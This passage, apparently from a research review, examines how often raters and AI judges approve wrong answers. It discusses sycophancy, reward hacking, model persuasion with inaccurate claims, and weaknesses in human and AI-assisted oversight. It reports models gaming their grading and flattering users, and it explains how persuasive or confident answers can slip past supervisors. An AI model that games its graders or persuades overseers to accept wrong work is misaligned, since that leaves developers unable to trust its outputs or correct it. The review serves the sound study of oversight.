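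The choice of reward also matters. Zhou repeated the training with a reward for correct answers, and accuracy rose by 3 points while the difference between approval and accuracy barely changed. Wang's 1.5B model gained 5.4 points with a similar reward, but the 0.5B model had no clear gain. Developers can use such a reward only where they have an answer key, though they may not always need this kind of reward. When Chandna and colleagues repaired the reading experiment of Wen and colleagues, accuracy rose even though the reward came from a model of general human preferences.

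On factual questions, correct rewards may add little. Yue and Vance found that training with a grader's knowledge corrected only about one answer in a hundred on new questions, because training can only select from answers the model already gives. Mathematics leaves more room for improvement. *FAPO* (2025) examines solutions that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning and still earn the reward. In a simulation, these were most common early on and became much rarer as the model got better at full solutions, though the paper also says they persist during training.

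Changing how the judge works can also stop the fooling rate from rising. Zhou's judge accepted 72% of wrong answers when told to recompute the solution, but only 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer before using the model's. With this second procedure as the training reward, the fooling rate stayed at zero. The protection depends on the judge being able to solve the problem. If the judge's answer is independent of the model's and it accepts only exact matches, its fooling rate is at most 1 − s, where s is the share of the problems the model got wrong that the judge can solve. On superhuman tasks, people may be unable to solve any of these problems, and the limit would then be 100%.

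### The flattering version of ChatGPT

The flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 is the best-documented case of selection for approval going wrong in a widely used product. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

The trial before launch was poorly suited to catching the problem. Its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal the update had trained on, so flattery could also improve the model's results in the trial. OpenAI's pre-launch checks included no test specifically for flattery. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says the company focused too much on short-term feedback and promises to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

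Chandna and colleagues distinguish feedback from users from that of paid annotators, which standard RLHF uses. A user rates an answer about their own life or work, usually without instructions, and may reward it for being pleasant. A developer can give annotators written criteria, have them compare several answers, and check their verdicts against experts'. That should make annotators harder to flatter, though it doesn't help them with errors they can't see. The episode is therefore strong evidence about training on users' reactions, but weaker evidence about training on careful ratings. It also provides no fooling rate, because OpenAI did not report how many wrong answers users had approved.

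### Whether models come to aim at approval

Training can reward a model for misleading answers without making it want approval or intend to mislead anyone. Turner argues this in *Reward is not the optimization target*, an essay about training methods such as PPO, the algorithm Gao and colleagues used. He describes reward as a signal that changes the network during training, and argues that the resulting model need not care about reward any more than about other details of its training.

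Others disagree. *When is reward ever the optimization target* cites the pseudonymous writer Gwern as arguing that reward is the target for a broad range of learning algorithms, and asks for proofs or experiments that would settle the matter. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training from human feedback, said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that he is worried that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to game their grading.

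Turner and Christiano could both be right, because a model can game its grading out of habit. The cheating rates from 2026 show that models cheat, but not why. Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. Tests with impossible tasks can't reveal this preference, because the model can't complete the task. A better test would give a model a solvable problem and a faulty checker that rejects the correct solution but accepts a fake one, and tell the model about the fault. A model that has merely picked up bad habits might still submit the correct solution, while one that aims at reward would submit the fake.

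## Whether more persuasive models make wrong answers more believable

A wrong answer can look right because it comes with a convincing argument. If models grow more persuasive as they grow more capable, F(g) could rise even for errors that raters can notice.

Researchers have mostly measured persuasion on political questions, which have no answer key. They ask people to rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, and measure how far a model's arguments shift the average. This research doesn't measure fooling rates, but it covers a far wider range of models than the rater experiments do, and it includes a published forecast that later work has tested.

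### A forecast from model size

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, had 24 models write 720 messages of about 200 words on ten US political issues. They then surveyed 25,982 people, most of whom read one message first. The models ranged from 70 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, for which the researchers assumed 300 billion. With N as the number of parameters in billions, their fitted curve is

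shift in agreement = 5.77 + 1.26 × ln(N / 37.9)

This gives a shift of 3.6 points for a model with 7 billion parameters and 8.4 points for one with 300 billion. Every tenfold increase in size adds 2.9 points, so each further gain requires ten times as many additional parameters as the last. Some small models were more persuasive than the curve predicts, and one with 7 billion parameters was not significantly less persuasive than the two largest.

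A logarithmic curve has no ceiling, but the researchers predicted one because of another result. They scored each message on whether it was legible, stayed on topic and argued for the assigned side. After they adjusted for this score, model size no longer significantly predicted persuasiveness, and the largest models already had perfect scores. If larger models are more persuasive only because they meet these criteria more often, making them larger still should add little persuasiveness.

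The researchers sensibly hedged this prediction. They had not trained any model to persuade, and they thought larger models might have abilities that a 200-word message could not bring out. In the preprint, *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion* (2024), they wrote that larger models "will not" be much more persuasive in such messages, but they changed this to "may not" in the published version.

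### What the forecast left out

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 people in the UK, covering 19 models and 707 political issues. Most participants talked with a model, for about nine minutes on average, while some only read a message.

Conversations with GPT-4o were 2.9 points more persuasive than its single messages, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 3.6 points. These are gains of 41% and 52%, which implies that the single messages shifted people by about 7.2 and 6.9 points. GPT-4.5 took more than five times as much computing power to train, by the paper's estimates, yet its single messages were no more persuasive than GPT-4o's. The two single-message figures come from separate experiments, so the comparison is rough, but it agrees with the earlier forecast.

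The forecast missed most of the other ways to make a model more persuasive.

| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on the share of claims that were accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the training compute | +1.6 points | higher, when later training was the same |
| Conversation instead of one message | +2.9 to +3.6 | not given |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 points |
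| Choosing the most persuasive of at least 12 replies (open models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | +2.3 | −10 to −16 for GPT-4.5 and the newer GPT-4o |
| Personal information about the user | +0.4 | not given |

The two versions of GPT-4o were probably the same size and differed in their post-training, the stage that includes RLHF. That difference raised persuasiveness by slightly more than the 3.2 points the fitted line predicts from a hundred times as much compute.

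Best-of-n selection used a reward model to predict how far each candidate reply would change someone's mind, then picked the reply with the highest score. This raised a model with 8 billion parameters from about 6 points to about 9, level with the older GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only 0.6 points, perhaps because their candidate replies were too similar for selection to matter much.

### Why the most persuasive settings were the least accurate

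Hackenburg and colleagues found that models were most persuasive when they filled a conversation with factual claims. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The researchers had a model with web search check 466,769 claims, and it rated 81% of them as accurate. Its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers.

Accuracy mostly fell where persuasion rose. The newer GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to use facts and evidence, compared with 78% with other prompts. In the most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training, models made 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7%, or about 6.6, were inaccurate. Across all conditions, they averaged 5.6 claims per conversation, of which 16.0%, or about 0.9, were inaccurate.

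The inaccurate claims may be a by-product of making so many claims rather than what persuades people. After the researchers accounted for the total number of claims, the number of inaccurate ones did not predict persuasion. They also told one model to fabricate information, and it became no more persuasive, but this test was weak because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

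More persuasive models aren't always less accurate. Among models with the same post-training, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. Training a model to imitate persuasive conversations made it 4.9 points more accurate and no more persuasive. Models became more persuasive but less accurate mainly when training or prompting pushed them towards persuasion. Whether the false claims themselves persuade people hardly matters for forecasting fooling rates, because if they work as well as true ones, raters' approval provides no training signal against them.

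### Volume, speed and expert debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with skilled people, using 18,978 conversations across four experiments. The 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, helped choose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for cash prizes. The AI models still shifted attitudes by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. They also shifted attitudes by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers and 8.2 points more than ordinary online workers.

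The debaters wrote 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds to write each one, while the models wrote 294 words almost instantly. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore ran a version in which the models had to match the debaters' length and speed. They also coached 43 of the debaters, who could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The unrestricted models beat the coached debaters by 4.1 points, but the restricted models only tied.

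The restriction changed length and speed together, so the experiment can't show which mattered more. The researchers attribute the lead to the number of claims, which fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%.

The number of claims can't fully explain persuasiveness. Coaching raised the number of claims debaters made per conversation by 54%, from roughly 3 to 4.6, but did not make the debaters significantly more persuasive. The restricted models made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters but were only equally persuasive.

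People were also poor at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that the persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate. Nobody had asked them to look for errors, so raters who are asked to might do better.

### A second lever that did not carry over

Telling a model to use facts and evidence can make it more or less persuasive, depending on the model. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested this kind of prompt with 19,145 people and seven models released in 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the share of people taking its side by 20.3 percentage points with the prompt and 17.4 without it. For GPT-5, the prompt reduced the effect from 20.4 points to 11.0. GPT-4.1 had shown a smaller drop in an earlier experiment, so GPT-5's drop is probably not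 a fluke.

Chen and colleagues also had a model rate how much each conversation relied on sources, evidence and numbers, and the rating had no clear relation to how much people's views shifted. This is compatible with the results on claim counts, because a conversation can make many checkable claims without citing a source for any of them. Direct suggestions to act, such as signing a petition, were associated with larger shifts, though a model may make such suggestions because the person is already being persuaded.

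Claude models were generally the most persuasive and Grok 4 the least. On the minimum wage, where the estimates were most precise, Claude Sonnet 4.5 persuaded 16.7% of people and Grok 4 persuaded 10.7%, relative to people who had no persuasive conversation. Yet xAI had reported that Grok 4 scored about twice as high on a broad expert-level exam as a leading OpenAI model from three months earlier. A high score on such tests is evidently a poor guide to how persuasive a model will be.

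*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) studied Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in three countries. How often the model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how often it changed beliefs or behaviour, so counting those tactics is not a reliable way to measure its influence.

The forecast from model size was reasonable for single messages from models not trained to persuade, but it was a poor guide to persuasion in general because the data didn't cover conversation, post-training or the volume of information. A curve fitted to today's fooling rates has the same weakness. If raters now read one finished answer but later question an agent for an hour, today's data don't show how that hour affects their judgment.

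### Arguing for right and wrong answers

A shift in political attitudes doesn't show that someone will accept a wrong answer. Two sets of experiments test this more directly, because the questions had known answers and the researchers chose which answer the model would defend.

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers in a quiz of ten questions, each with two possible answers. Most quiz takers chatted with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned money for persuading them. The persuader argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others.

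Quiz takers working alone chose the wrong answer about 30% of the time. When Claude argued for the wrong answer, they chose it about 46% of the time, compared with 35% when a human argued for it. When Claude argued for the right answer, accuracy rose from 70% to 82%. DeepSeek v3, tested later on a partly different set of questions, was also better than people at arguing for wrong answers, but not significantly better at arguing for right ones.

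In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked university students 30 difficult questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. Each student then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5, which argued for an answer the researchers had assigned. The table gives the share of people who chose the answer the persuader defended, so the last column is a fooling rate.

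| Persuader and setting | When the answer was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all quiz questions (Liu and colleagues) | 89% | 46% |
| Paid people, same questions | 85% | 35% |
| DeepSeek v3, trivia and illusions | 92% | 35% |
| Paid people, same two kinds of question | 90% | 28% |
| GPT-4.5, first discussion, students confident (Jones and colleagues) | 84% | 57% |
| GPT-4.5, last discussion, students unsure | 76% | 82% |

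The quiz results include people who would have chosen the defended answer anyway. The GPT-4.5 results cover only cases where the model argued against the student's original answer, so the two sets of percentages aren't directly comparable. The last row comes from an experiment in which students learned the correct answer after each discussion.

The more useful comparison is between the two columns. When students had been confident, GPT-4.5 was far more convincing when it was right. When they had been unsure, it was six points more convincing when it was wrong, but that difference could easily be chance. Jones and colleagues suggest that unsure students knew too little to detect a falsehood.

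This is the most worrying result here for a forecast of F(g). As models become more capable than their raters, more questions will resemble the ones those students were unsure about, and a rater's approval will become weaker evidence that an answer is right. However, confidence is only a rough measure of knowledge. The researchers picked questions that mislead intuition, and students answered only about half of them correctly on their own.

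### How much the argument itself adds

People might accept a model's wrong answer because they trust the model, not because its argument persuades them. Jones and colleagues separated the effect of trust from that of argument in an experiment with 420 students. The last question was one the student had already answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%, and the AI always favoured the wrong answer. Some students discussed the question with GPT-4.5, while others saw a single line stating that the wrong answer was correct.

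The single line persuaded 17% of students, and the conversation persuaded 42%. The argument seems to have added about 25 points to the fooling rate, on questions where people had been confident and right. Some of this gap may come from the instructions, which described the line as a hint from an experimental AI assistant but the conversation partner only as an adviser.

Evidence is mixed on whether people learn to resist being persuaded of wrong answers. In the quiz, Claude's success at persuading people of wrong answers fell by about 1.6 points per question, or 14 points between the first and the tenth, while its success with right answers did not fall significantly. GPT-4.5's success did not fall in the same way. When students got no feedback on their answers, it won the last discussion about 89% of the time, whether it had been right in all four earlier discussions or in none. When they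 did get feedback, it won 95% of the time after four right answers and 61% after four wrong ones. Such feedback requires an answer key, which raters of superhuman work would not have.

There is also no agreed explanation of what makes a model's wrong answers convincing. Liu and colleagues found that Claude's use of words such as "absolutely" and "completely" partly explained its lead over people. But in the debater experiments, the models used fewer such words than people did and still won.

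### From quiz takers to raters

Liu and colleagues paid quiz takers for correct answers, and Claude still led them to the wrong one 46% of the time. Developers also pay raters to be right, which should make them more careful than people in a political survey, but pay doesn't give raters knowledge they lack.

Being able to check an answer probably matters more. Both sets of experiments barred people from looking anything up, whereas many raters can search, calculate or run code. When Recchia and colleagues required programmers to support their verdicts with tests, the programmers accepted only about 2% of flawed programs. A persuasive explanation should do little to convince a rater that a program works when it has just failed a test. Rates from persuasion experiments are therefore probably too high for raters who can check the work. They may be a better guide to superhuman tasks, where raters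 can check little themselves and must rely on the model's explanation.

Nobody argued the other side in these experiments. An opponent can reverse the effect of greater persuasiveness, as happened in Khan and colleagues' debates.

The models were also following instructions to persuade, and GPT-4.5 had explicit permission to give false information. But training on ratings can make answers more persuasive without any such instruction.

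When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people from the political experiments again five to ten months later, the average effect of the AI conversations had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This decline does not protect raters, because they record their verdicts straight after reading, when the effect is strongest, and training uses those verdicts even if the raters later have doubts.

### What a limit on length would change

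Since the models lost their lead over debaters when they had to write short messages slowly, a developer might consider limiting the length of answers that raters see. Shorter answers would be easier to check. Suppose an argument depends on one false claim, and a rater has time to check six claims chosen at random. The chance of checking the false one is 16% if the argument contains 37 claims and 50% if it contains 12.

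However, a limit would leave most of the persuasion in place. The restricted models lost about 4 of their 14 points and were still as persuasive as coached elite debaters. Claude wrote about 70 words per quiz question across roughly two messages, so the 51-word target from the debater experiment would rarely have affected it. Even a single line misled 17% of the people in the students' experiment who had been confident of the right answer. Slowing a model down would make no difference to a rater who reads a finished answer at their own pace.

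Training could also make models more persuasive within the 50-word limit. The researchers set that limit through prompts, using models that nobody had trained to persuade in so few words. If developers trained models on ratings of short answers, the training would favour the short answers that raters found most convincing.

A strict length limit might even raise the fooling rate for proofs and programs. A gap is easier to hide in a long proof, but a long proof also sets out the steps a rater needs to check. If the limit forces the model to leave those steps out, the rater is less likely to find the error.

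## What raters know, when they defer and how help changes their accuracy

How often raters accept wrong answers depends on what they already know, how much they trust the model and what help they have. All three can change as models improve, so a measured fooling rate can go out of date even if the questions stay the same.

### When people and a weak model did better together

In 2022, Bowman and colleagues reported the most hopeful early result. They had people answer 100 questions on each of two tests while chatting with a 52-billion-parameter assistant that often got such questions wrong. One test used timed questions about the QuALITY stories, and the other MMLU exam questions.

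| | Exam questions (MMLU) | Reading questions (QuALITY) |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model, asked directly | 57% | 59% |
| Model, best of 20 reasoned answers | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

With the model's help, people beat its best score by about 10 points on each test, and their own unaided scores by 18 and 28 points. But on the exam questions their average confidence rose from 54% to 80%, taking them from slightly underconfident to slightly overconfident. Even when the combined vote of the four people reached the maximum confidence of 99%, the answer was wrong 19% of the time. Bowman and colleagues saw people accept plausible-sounding false claims because they knew too little to check them.

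Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed these conversations in *Confirmation bias* (2025), a separate paper from FindTheFlaws. On the exam questions, longer conversations tended to end in wrong answers, the opposite of what we might expect if skilful questioning had exposed the model's errors. People took 4.5 turns on average when they ended up right and 5.6 when wrong, and a repeat of the experiment gave 3.6 and 5.8. On the reading questions, length made no difference.

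Recchia and colleagues suggest that people answered from their own knowledge when they could and trusted the model when they couldn't. Harder questions probably also led to longer conversations, so the pattern alone doesn't establish this. But simple arithmetic shows that this rule could account for the whole exam result.

Suppose a person knows a share k of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest. An unaided score of 57.2% then implies that k is about 43%. If the person takes the model's word on everything else, and the model is right with probability a,

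accuracy = k + (1 − k)a

With a at 57.2%, the model's score when asked directly, this gives 75.6%, close to the measured 75.4%. The match is partly luck, because questions that people can't answer are probably harder for the model too. The same calculation gives 72% for the reading questions, where people reached 77%. On those questions, people also checked the model by asking it for a quotation and looking for the words in the story.

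Under this rule, people beat the directly questioned model by k(1 − a), or 18 points on the exam questions. If the model were right 95% of the time, the gain would be 2 points, and if it also correctly answered every question the person could answer, there would be no gain. The 2022 result is therefore weak evidence that people can supervise models more knowledgeable than they are.

### Judging a model that is right three times in four

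Recchia and colleagues ran their own experiments on subjects that few people know: contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban. In the first experiment, they gave 192 people recruited online four questions each, with two possible answers per question. The model had answered three of the four correctly when the researchers tested it beforehand. (The paper names both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as the model.) Participants knew only that it was right most of the time. They made a first guess, chatted with the model and answered again, without looking anything up.

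Accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, still below the model's own 75%. People would have done better by copying the model every time.

The fooling rate was high on questions the model had got wrong, which the average doesn't show. Each person faced one such question, and only 72 of the 192 answered it correctly. The other 120, or about 62%, chose the wrong answer or stayed undecided. Some of the 72 successes were partly due to luck. In 20, the model argued for the right answer during the chat, contradicting its earlier answer. In another 12, the person misclicked, broke the rules, already knew the answer or learned nothing useful. The remaining 40 people caught the model contradicting itself or pieced the answer together from several replies. A model that stays consistent would give people fewer contradictions to find.

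Half of the people first read two arguments written by the model, one for each answer. They moved less towards the model's answer than the other group did, and they were significantly more accurate when it was wrong. Their overall accuracy of 73% was not significantly better than the other group's 69%, partly because the model was wrong on only a quarter of the questions. The analysis that found the benefit was unplanned, so the result needs repeating, but the change is easy to test.

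The other experiment gave people more time and better tools. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in the UK to answer 48 similar questions each over several weeks. For each question, people read GPT-4's reasoning and its answer, which was again right 75% of the time, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half also received a list of things to look up, written by GPT-4. The list didn't help. People scored 73% with it and 74% without it. Ten people who did their research without seeing any AI answer also averaged 73%.

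People who researched GPT-4's answers became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. This happened even among those who earned an extra $15 for each correct answer. The researchers attribute the increase to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. A wrong answer usually contains several true statements. Someone who looks up two Lojban words and finds that GPT-4 translated them correctly may trust the whole answer more, even if its grammar is wrong.

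A rater can reason correctly and still become more confident in a wrong answer. Suppose right answers contain five true claims, and wrong answers contain four true claims and one false one. A rater who starts out 75% confident, checks four claims at random and finds them all true should end up 94% confident, and will sometimes be wrong. But when the answer is wrong, checking four claims would reveal the false one 80% of the time, so a careful rater's average confidence in wrong answers should fall. In the experiment it rose, so 20 minutes of research did not protect people from GPT-4's mistakes. Misleading websites could explain part of the rise, if they contain the same mistakes.

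Reading GPT-4's answers also made people's scores more alike. The standard deviation was 4 to 6 points among the 106 people who had read them and 12 points among the ten who had not. The two best of those ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than anyone who had read the answers, and the two worst scored 50% and 58%. If raters on a panel all rely on the same answer, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and a majority vote will correct few of them.

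### Why deferring is sensible and still raises the fooling rate

Trusting a model that is usually right is a reasonable way to answer correctly. In the chat experiment, someone who always accepted the model's answer would have scored 75%, and someone who ignored it about 55%. If a person's mistakes are independent of the model's, the model is right in 71% of their disagreements.

However, the person who always defers to the model has a fooling rate of 100%, while the one who ignores it has a rate of about 45%. The people in the experiment were between the two, with 71% accuracy and a fooling rate of about 62%.

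When a question has two possible answers, a rater who overrules the model improves accuracy only if their own judgement on that question is more reliable than the model's. If the model is right 99% of the time, the rater would need to be more than 99% sure. F(g) could therefore approach 100% without raters becoming lazier or models becoming more persuasive. Accepted errors would still be only 1% of outputs, which may be good enough for someone who just wants an answer.

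If 99% of a model's outputs are right, a rater who approves everything is right 99% of the time. But these approvals don't show which outputs are wrong, so they are not good enough for a developer who uses the ratings to train a model or check its safety. Developers could instead ask raters to lean towards rejection. If accepting a wrong output does c times as much harm as rejecting a right one, a rater should reject whenever the chance of an error exceeds 1/(1 + c), which is 10% when c = 9. A flat bonus for each correct verdict treats the two mistakes as equally bad, so raters who know little about the subject can earn most by agreeing with the model.

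### Standards that rise over time

Raters also change from month to month. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied 1.26 million votes that visitors to Chatbot Arena cast between May 2023 and August 2024. Every vote compared two models whose versions stayed fixed throughout. Visitors don't know which models they are comparing, and they can pick a winner, call a tie or vote that "both are bad".

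For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, compared with an average share of 17.1%. Individual voters became harsher over time, and people who joined later were harsher from their first vote. Adjusting for the language, content and difficulty of the prompts barely changed the result.

The ranking of the models stayed stable. When voters picked a winner in 2024, they chose the stronger model about two-thirds of the time, and that rate showed no trend.

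The votes can't show whether raters are getting better at spotting errors, because nobody recorded which answers were wrong and the public data don't include the text of the answers. Chen and colleagues describe a voter who rejects both answers when neither reaches some minimum quality. More rejections could mean that the minimum has risen or that voters notice more flaws, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't tell from the votes which it is. If voters had become much better at noticing flaws, they might also have picked the stronger model more often, but they did not.

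Raters can lower the fooling rate without gaining skill by becoming stricter about what they accept. Suppose they accept 40% of wrong outputs and 90% of right ones, then start rejecting a quarter of the outputs they used to accept, right and wrong alike. The fooling rate falls from 40% to 30%, but the share of right outputs they reject rises from 10% to 32.5%. A forecaster who tracked only the fooling rate would mistake this for better detection.

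Keeping some unchanged outputs in every round of rating makes the drift measurable. For 18 models with many votes, Chen and colleagues estimated each month's drift from votes on other models and subtracted it. This reduced the average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that long use of AI wears down the attention and skill people need to supervise it. When an agent repeatedly asks for approval, the person supervising it gradually stops reading the requests closely. If developers then train on those approvals, the agent may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to approve without checking.

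Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that following an agent's plan as it unfolds is much harder than assessing a search result, and that agents are improving faster than people can adjust. Their argument is plausible, but it draws mostly on research into older kinds of automation, early studies of AI use and users' own accounts. They report no fooling rate measured on the same supervisors over time. One of their proposals, to plant known errors in an agent's work and count how many the supervisor misses, would produce such a figure.

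### What AI help gains and loses

Another model might supply knowledge that raters lack. Average accuracy is a poor measure of this help, because advice can make raters more accurate on right answers but worse at catching wrong ones.

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) compared people with GPT-5-mini on questions about general knowledge, facts, long documents and deception. GPT-5-mini got 68.9% right, and the majority vote of a few people got 49.9%. Choosing between their answers based on confidence got 69.3% right, a small gain that could be due to chance. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, and the model's confidence was a poor predictor of which ones.

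The researchers showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each, on the questions where the model was least confident. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), Shi, Christ and colleagues tried two similar kinds of help on 3,957 questions, with 416 raters. In one, raters saw up to three candidate answers from Claude Sonnet. In the other, Gemini split the question into smaller tasks, filled in the parts it was confident about and left the rest to the rater.

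| Help | Human accuracy, without and with help | Change where the model was right | Change where the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two candidate answers (Xu and colleagues) | 28.4%, 38.3% | +17.4 points | +5.3 points, not significant |
| Three candidate answers (Shi and colleagues) | 62.5%, 61.7% | +7.3 points | −16.1 points |
| Smaller tasks (Shi and colleagues) | 62.5%, 64.5% | +11.5 points | −14.4 points |

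In the study by Shi and colleagues, Sonnet's help barely changed people's overall accuracy but made them much worse at correcting its mistakes. On questions that Sonnet got wrong, accuracy fell from 36.7% without its help to 20.6% with it. Unaided people could therefore correct Sonnet on 12.7% of all questions, compared with only about 7% for people who had its help. These figures are not exact fooling rates, because someone can reject the model's wrong answer and choose a different wrong one.

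People with help were also less accurate at judging safety. Unaided people recognised 89.7% of detailed unsafe plans for an AI agent, compared with 81.2% and 84.9% for people with the two kinds of help. Offering alternative answers did little to prevent mistakes. When Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another candidate was right, people choosing from the list found the right one only 11% of the time on one set of questions and 16% on another. Shi and colleagues caution that their comparison does not establish cause and effect.

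Splitting up a question can also remove the part that matters. When Xu and colleagues did this, accuracy rose by 25 points on the reading questions but fell to zero on three sets of questions about deception. GPT-5-mini divided the conversations by topic, such as gardening, and included no question about whether the AI in them was behaving suspiciously. Each deception set supplied only a handful of questions, so the explanation is more useful than the exact figure.

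Other kinds of help have worked better. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studies how people review legal requests to rule against a defendant who has not responded. Unaided reviewers did worse than the AI assistant on every requirement they checked. With its help, they caught most of its mistakes, and good advice helped them more than bad advice hurt them.

What the helper displays seems to strongly affect whether people rely on it appropriately. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, found that people checking facts relied too heavily on an AI that showed its verdict, explanation and confidence, but trusted it more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence.

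*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) compares conventional explanations of an AI's recommendation with "evaluative" help, which presents evidence for and against the options, among people reporting illegal content online. When the AI was wrong, evaluative help multiplied the odds of choosing the correct legal provision by about 11. For example, a success rate of 30% would rise to about 82%, or to 65% at the low end of the margin of error. People found near misses much harder to correct than mistakes that were plainly off topic. Training against ratings tends to leave near misses, so evaluative help may be less effective on the errors that remain.

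Spotting a helper's error does not always change the final rating. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted errors in some of an AI system's assessments of teaching videos, then had experts review the assessments. The experts flagged 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct outputs, so their fooling rate was at most 56%. They revised 21% of their own ratings after seeing wrong outputs and 17% after seeing right ones. Some of the ratings they left unchanged may already have been correct.

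### When the helper has the same blind spots

Suppose a rater working alone catches 40% of a model's errors. A helper catches 80% of the errors outside its own blind spots and none of those inside them. If a share s of the model's errors falls in the helper's blind spots, a rater who simply follows the helper catches

0.8 × (1 − s)

This is 80% when s is zero and 40% when s is one half, at which point the helper adds nothing. When s is three quarters, it is 20%, and the rater would do better alone.

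This loss comes from taking the helper's silence as a sign that nothing is wrong. A rater who judges first and then adds the helper's objections avoids it. If what the rater notices is independent of what the helper notices, together they catch 52% of errors even when s is three quarters.

Mitchell and colleagues similarly recommend having people record their own view before they see an agent's recommendation. Zhou's AI judge accepted far fewer wrong answers when it had to commit to its own answer first. But the people in both experiments by Recchia and colleagues also recorded a first guess, and many still deferred. Committing first is unlikely to help much when the rater's own answer is little better than chance.

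Several studies suggest that models often share blind spots, and that this may be becoming more common. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities increase. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The rate was substantially higher for more accurate models, and for models with the same developer or underlying architecture.

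Choosing a helper from another company may not solve the problem. According to *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), the errors of AI judges from different providers are about as correlated as those of judges from the same provider. This seems to conflict with the finding about developers, but one study used multiple-choice questions and the other used judgements of which response is better. Using a different type of judge may not help either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of Jev, a model built specifically for scoring.

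People's mistakes overlap less with a model's than two models' mistakes overlap with each other. In the study by Shi and colleagues, the correlation between errors was 0.41 for people and a model, and 0.60 for Sonnet and Gemini. Someone who always knew which of two answers to believe would score 78 to 79% by combining people with one of the models, but only 75% by combining the two models. However, nobody has a reliable way to know which answer to believe. The researchers tried 260 combinations of questions, confidence measures and answer sources, and the best rule they found for each one averaged 0.3 points worse than using the more accurate source alone.

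## Measuring errors where no human knows the answer

On a superhuman task, nobody may know which outputs are wrong, so researchers can't count how many of them raters accepted. They would still know how often raters approve, which depends on three other quantities:

approval rate = accuracy × approval of right outputs + (1 − accuracy) × fooling rate

Suppose raters approve 85% of all outputs and 90% of the right ones. If the fooling rate is 10%, the model must be right about 94% of the time. If it is 80%, the model is right only 50% of the time, because 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.85. The approval rate is the same in both cases, but accepted errors make up less than 1% of all outputs in the first and 40% in the second. Any fooling rate from zero to 85% fits these figures, with accuracy falling from 94% to zero as the fooling rate rises. Researchers also can't measure the 90% without knowing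 which outputs are right.

A small set of outputs with known answers helps, but it leaves a lot of uncertainty. The method of Feng and colleagues combines such a set with many verdicts from an AI judge to test whether a model's failure rate is below a chosen limit. Suppose the limit is 25%, and the set has 100 outputs, 25 of them wrong. The judge catches 60% of the wrong outputs and flags 10% of the right ones, so it should flag 22.5% of outputs from a model exactly at the limit. But to keep the risk of passing a model that isn't below the limit to 5%, their formula requires the judge to flag fewer than about 16.6% of 10,000 new outputs, which corresponds to a failure rate of 13%. Nearly all of the gap between 22.5% and 16.6% comes from having so few outputs with known answers, so collecting more verdicts would barely reduce it.

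### Proofs that a computer checks

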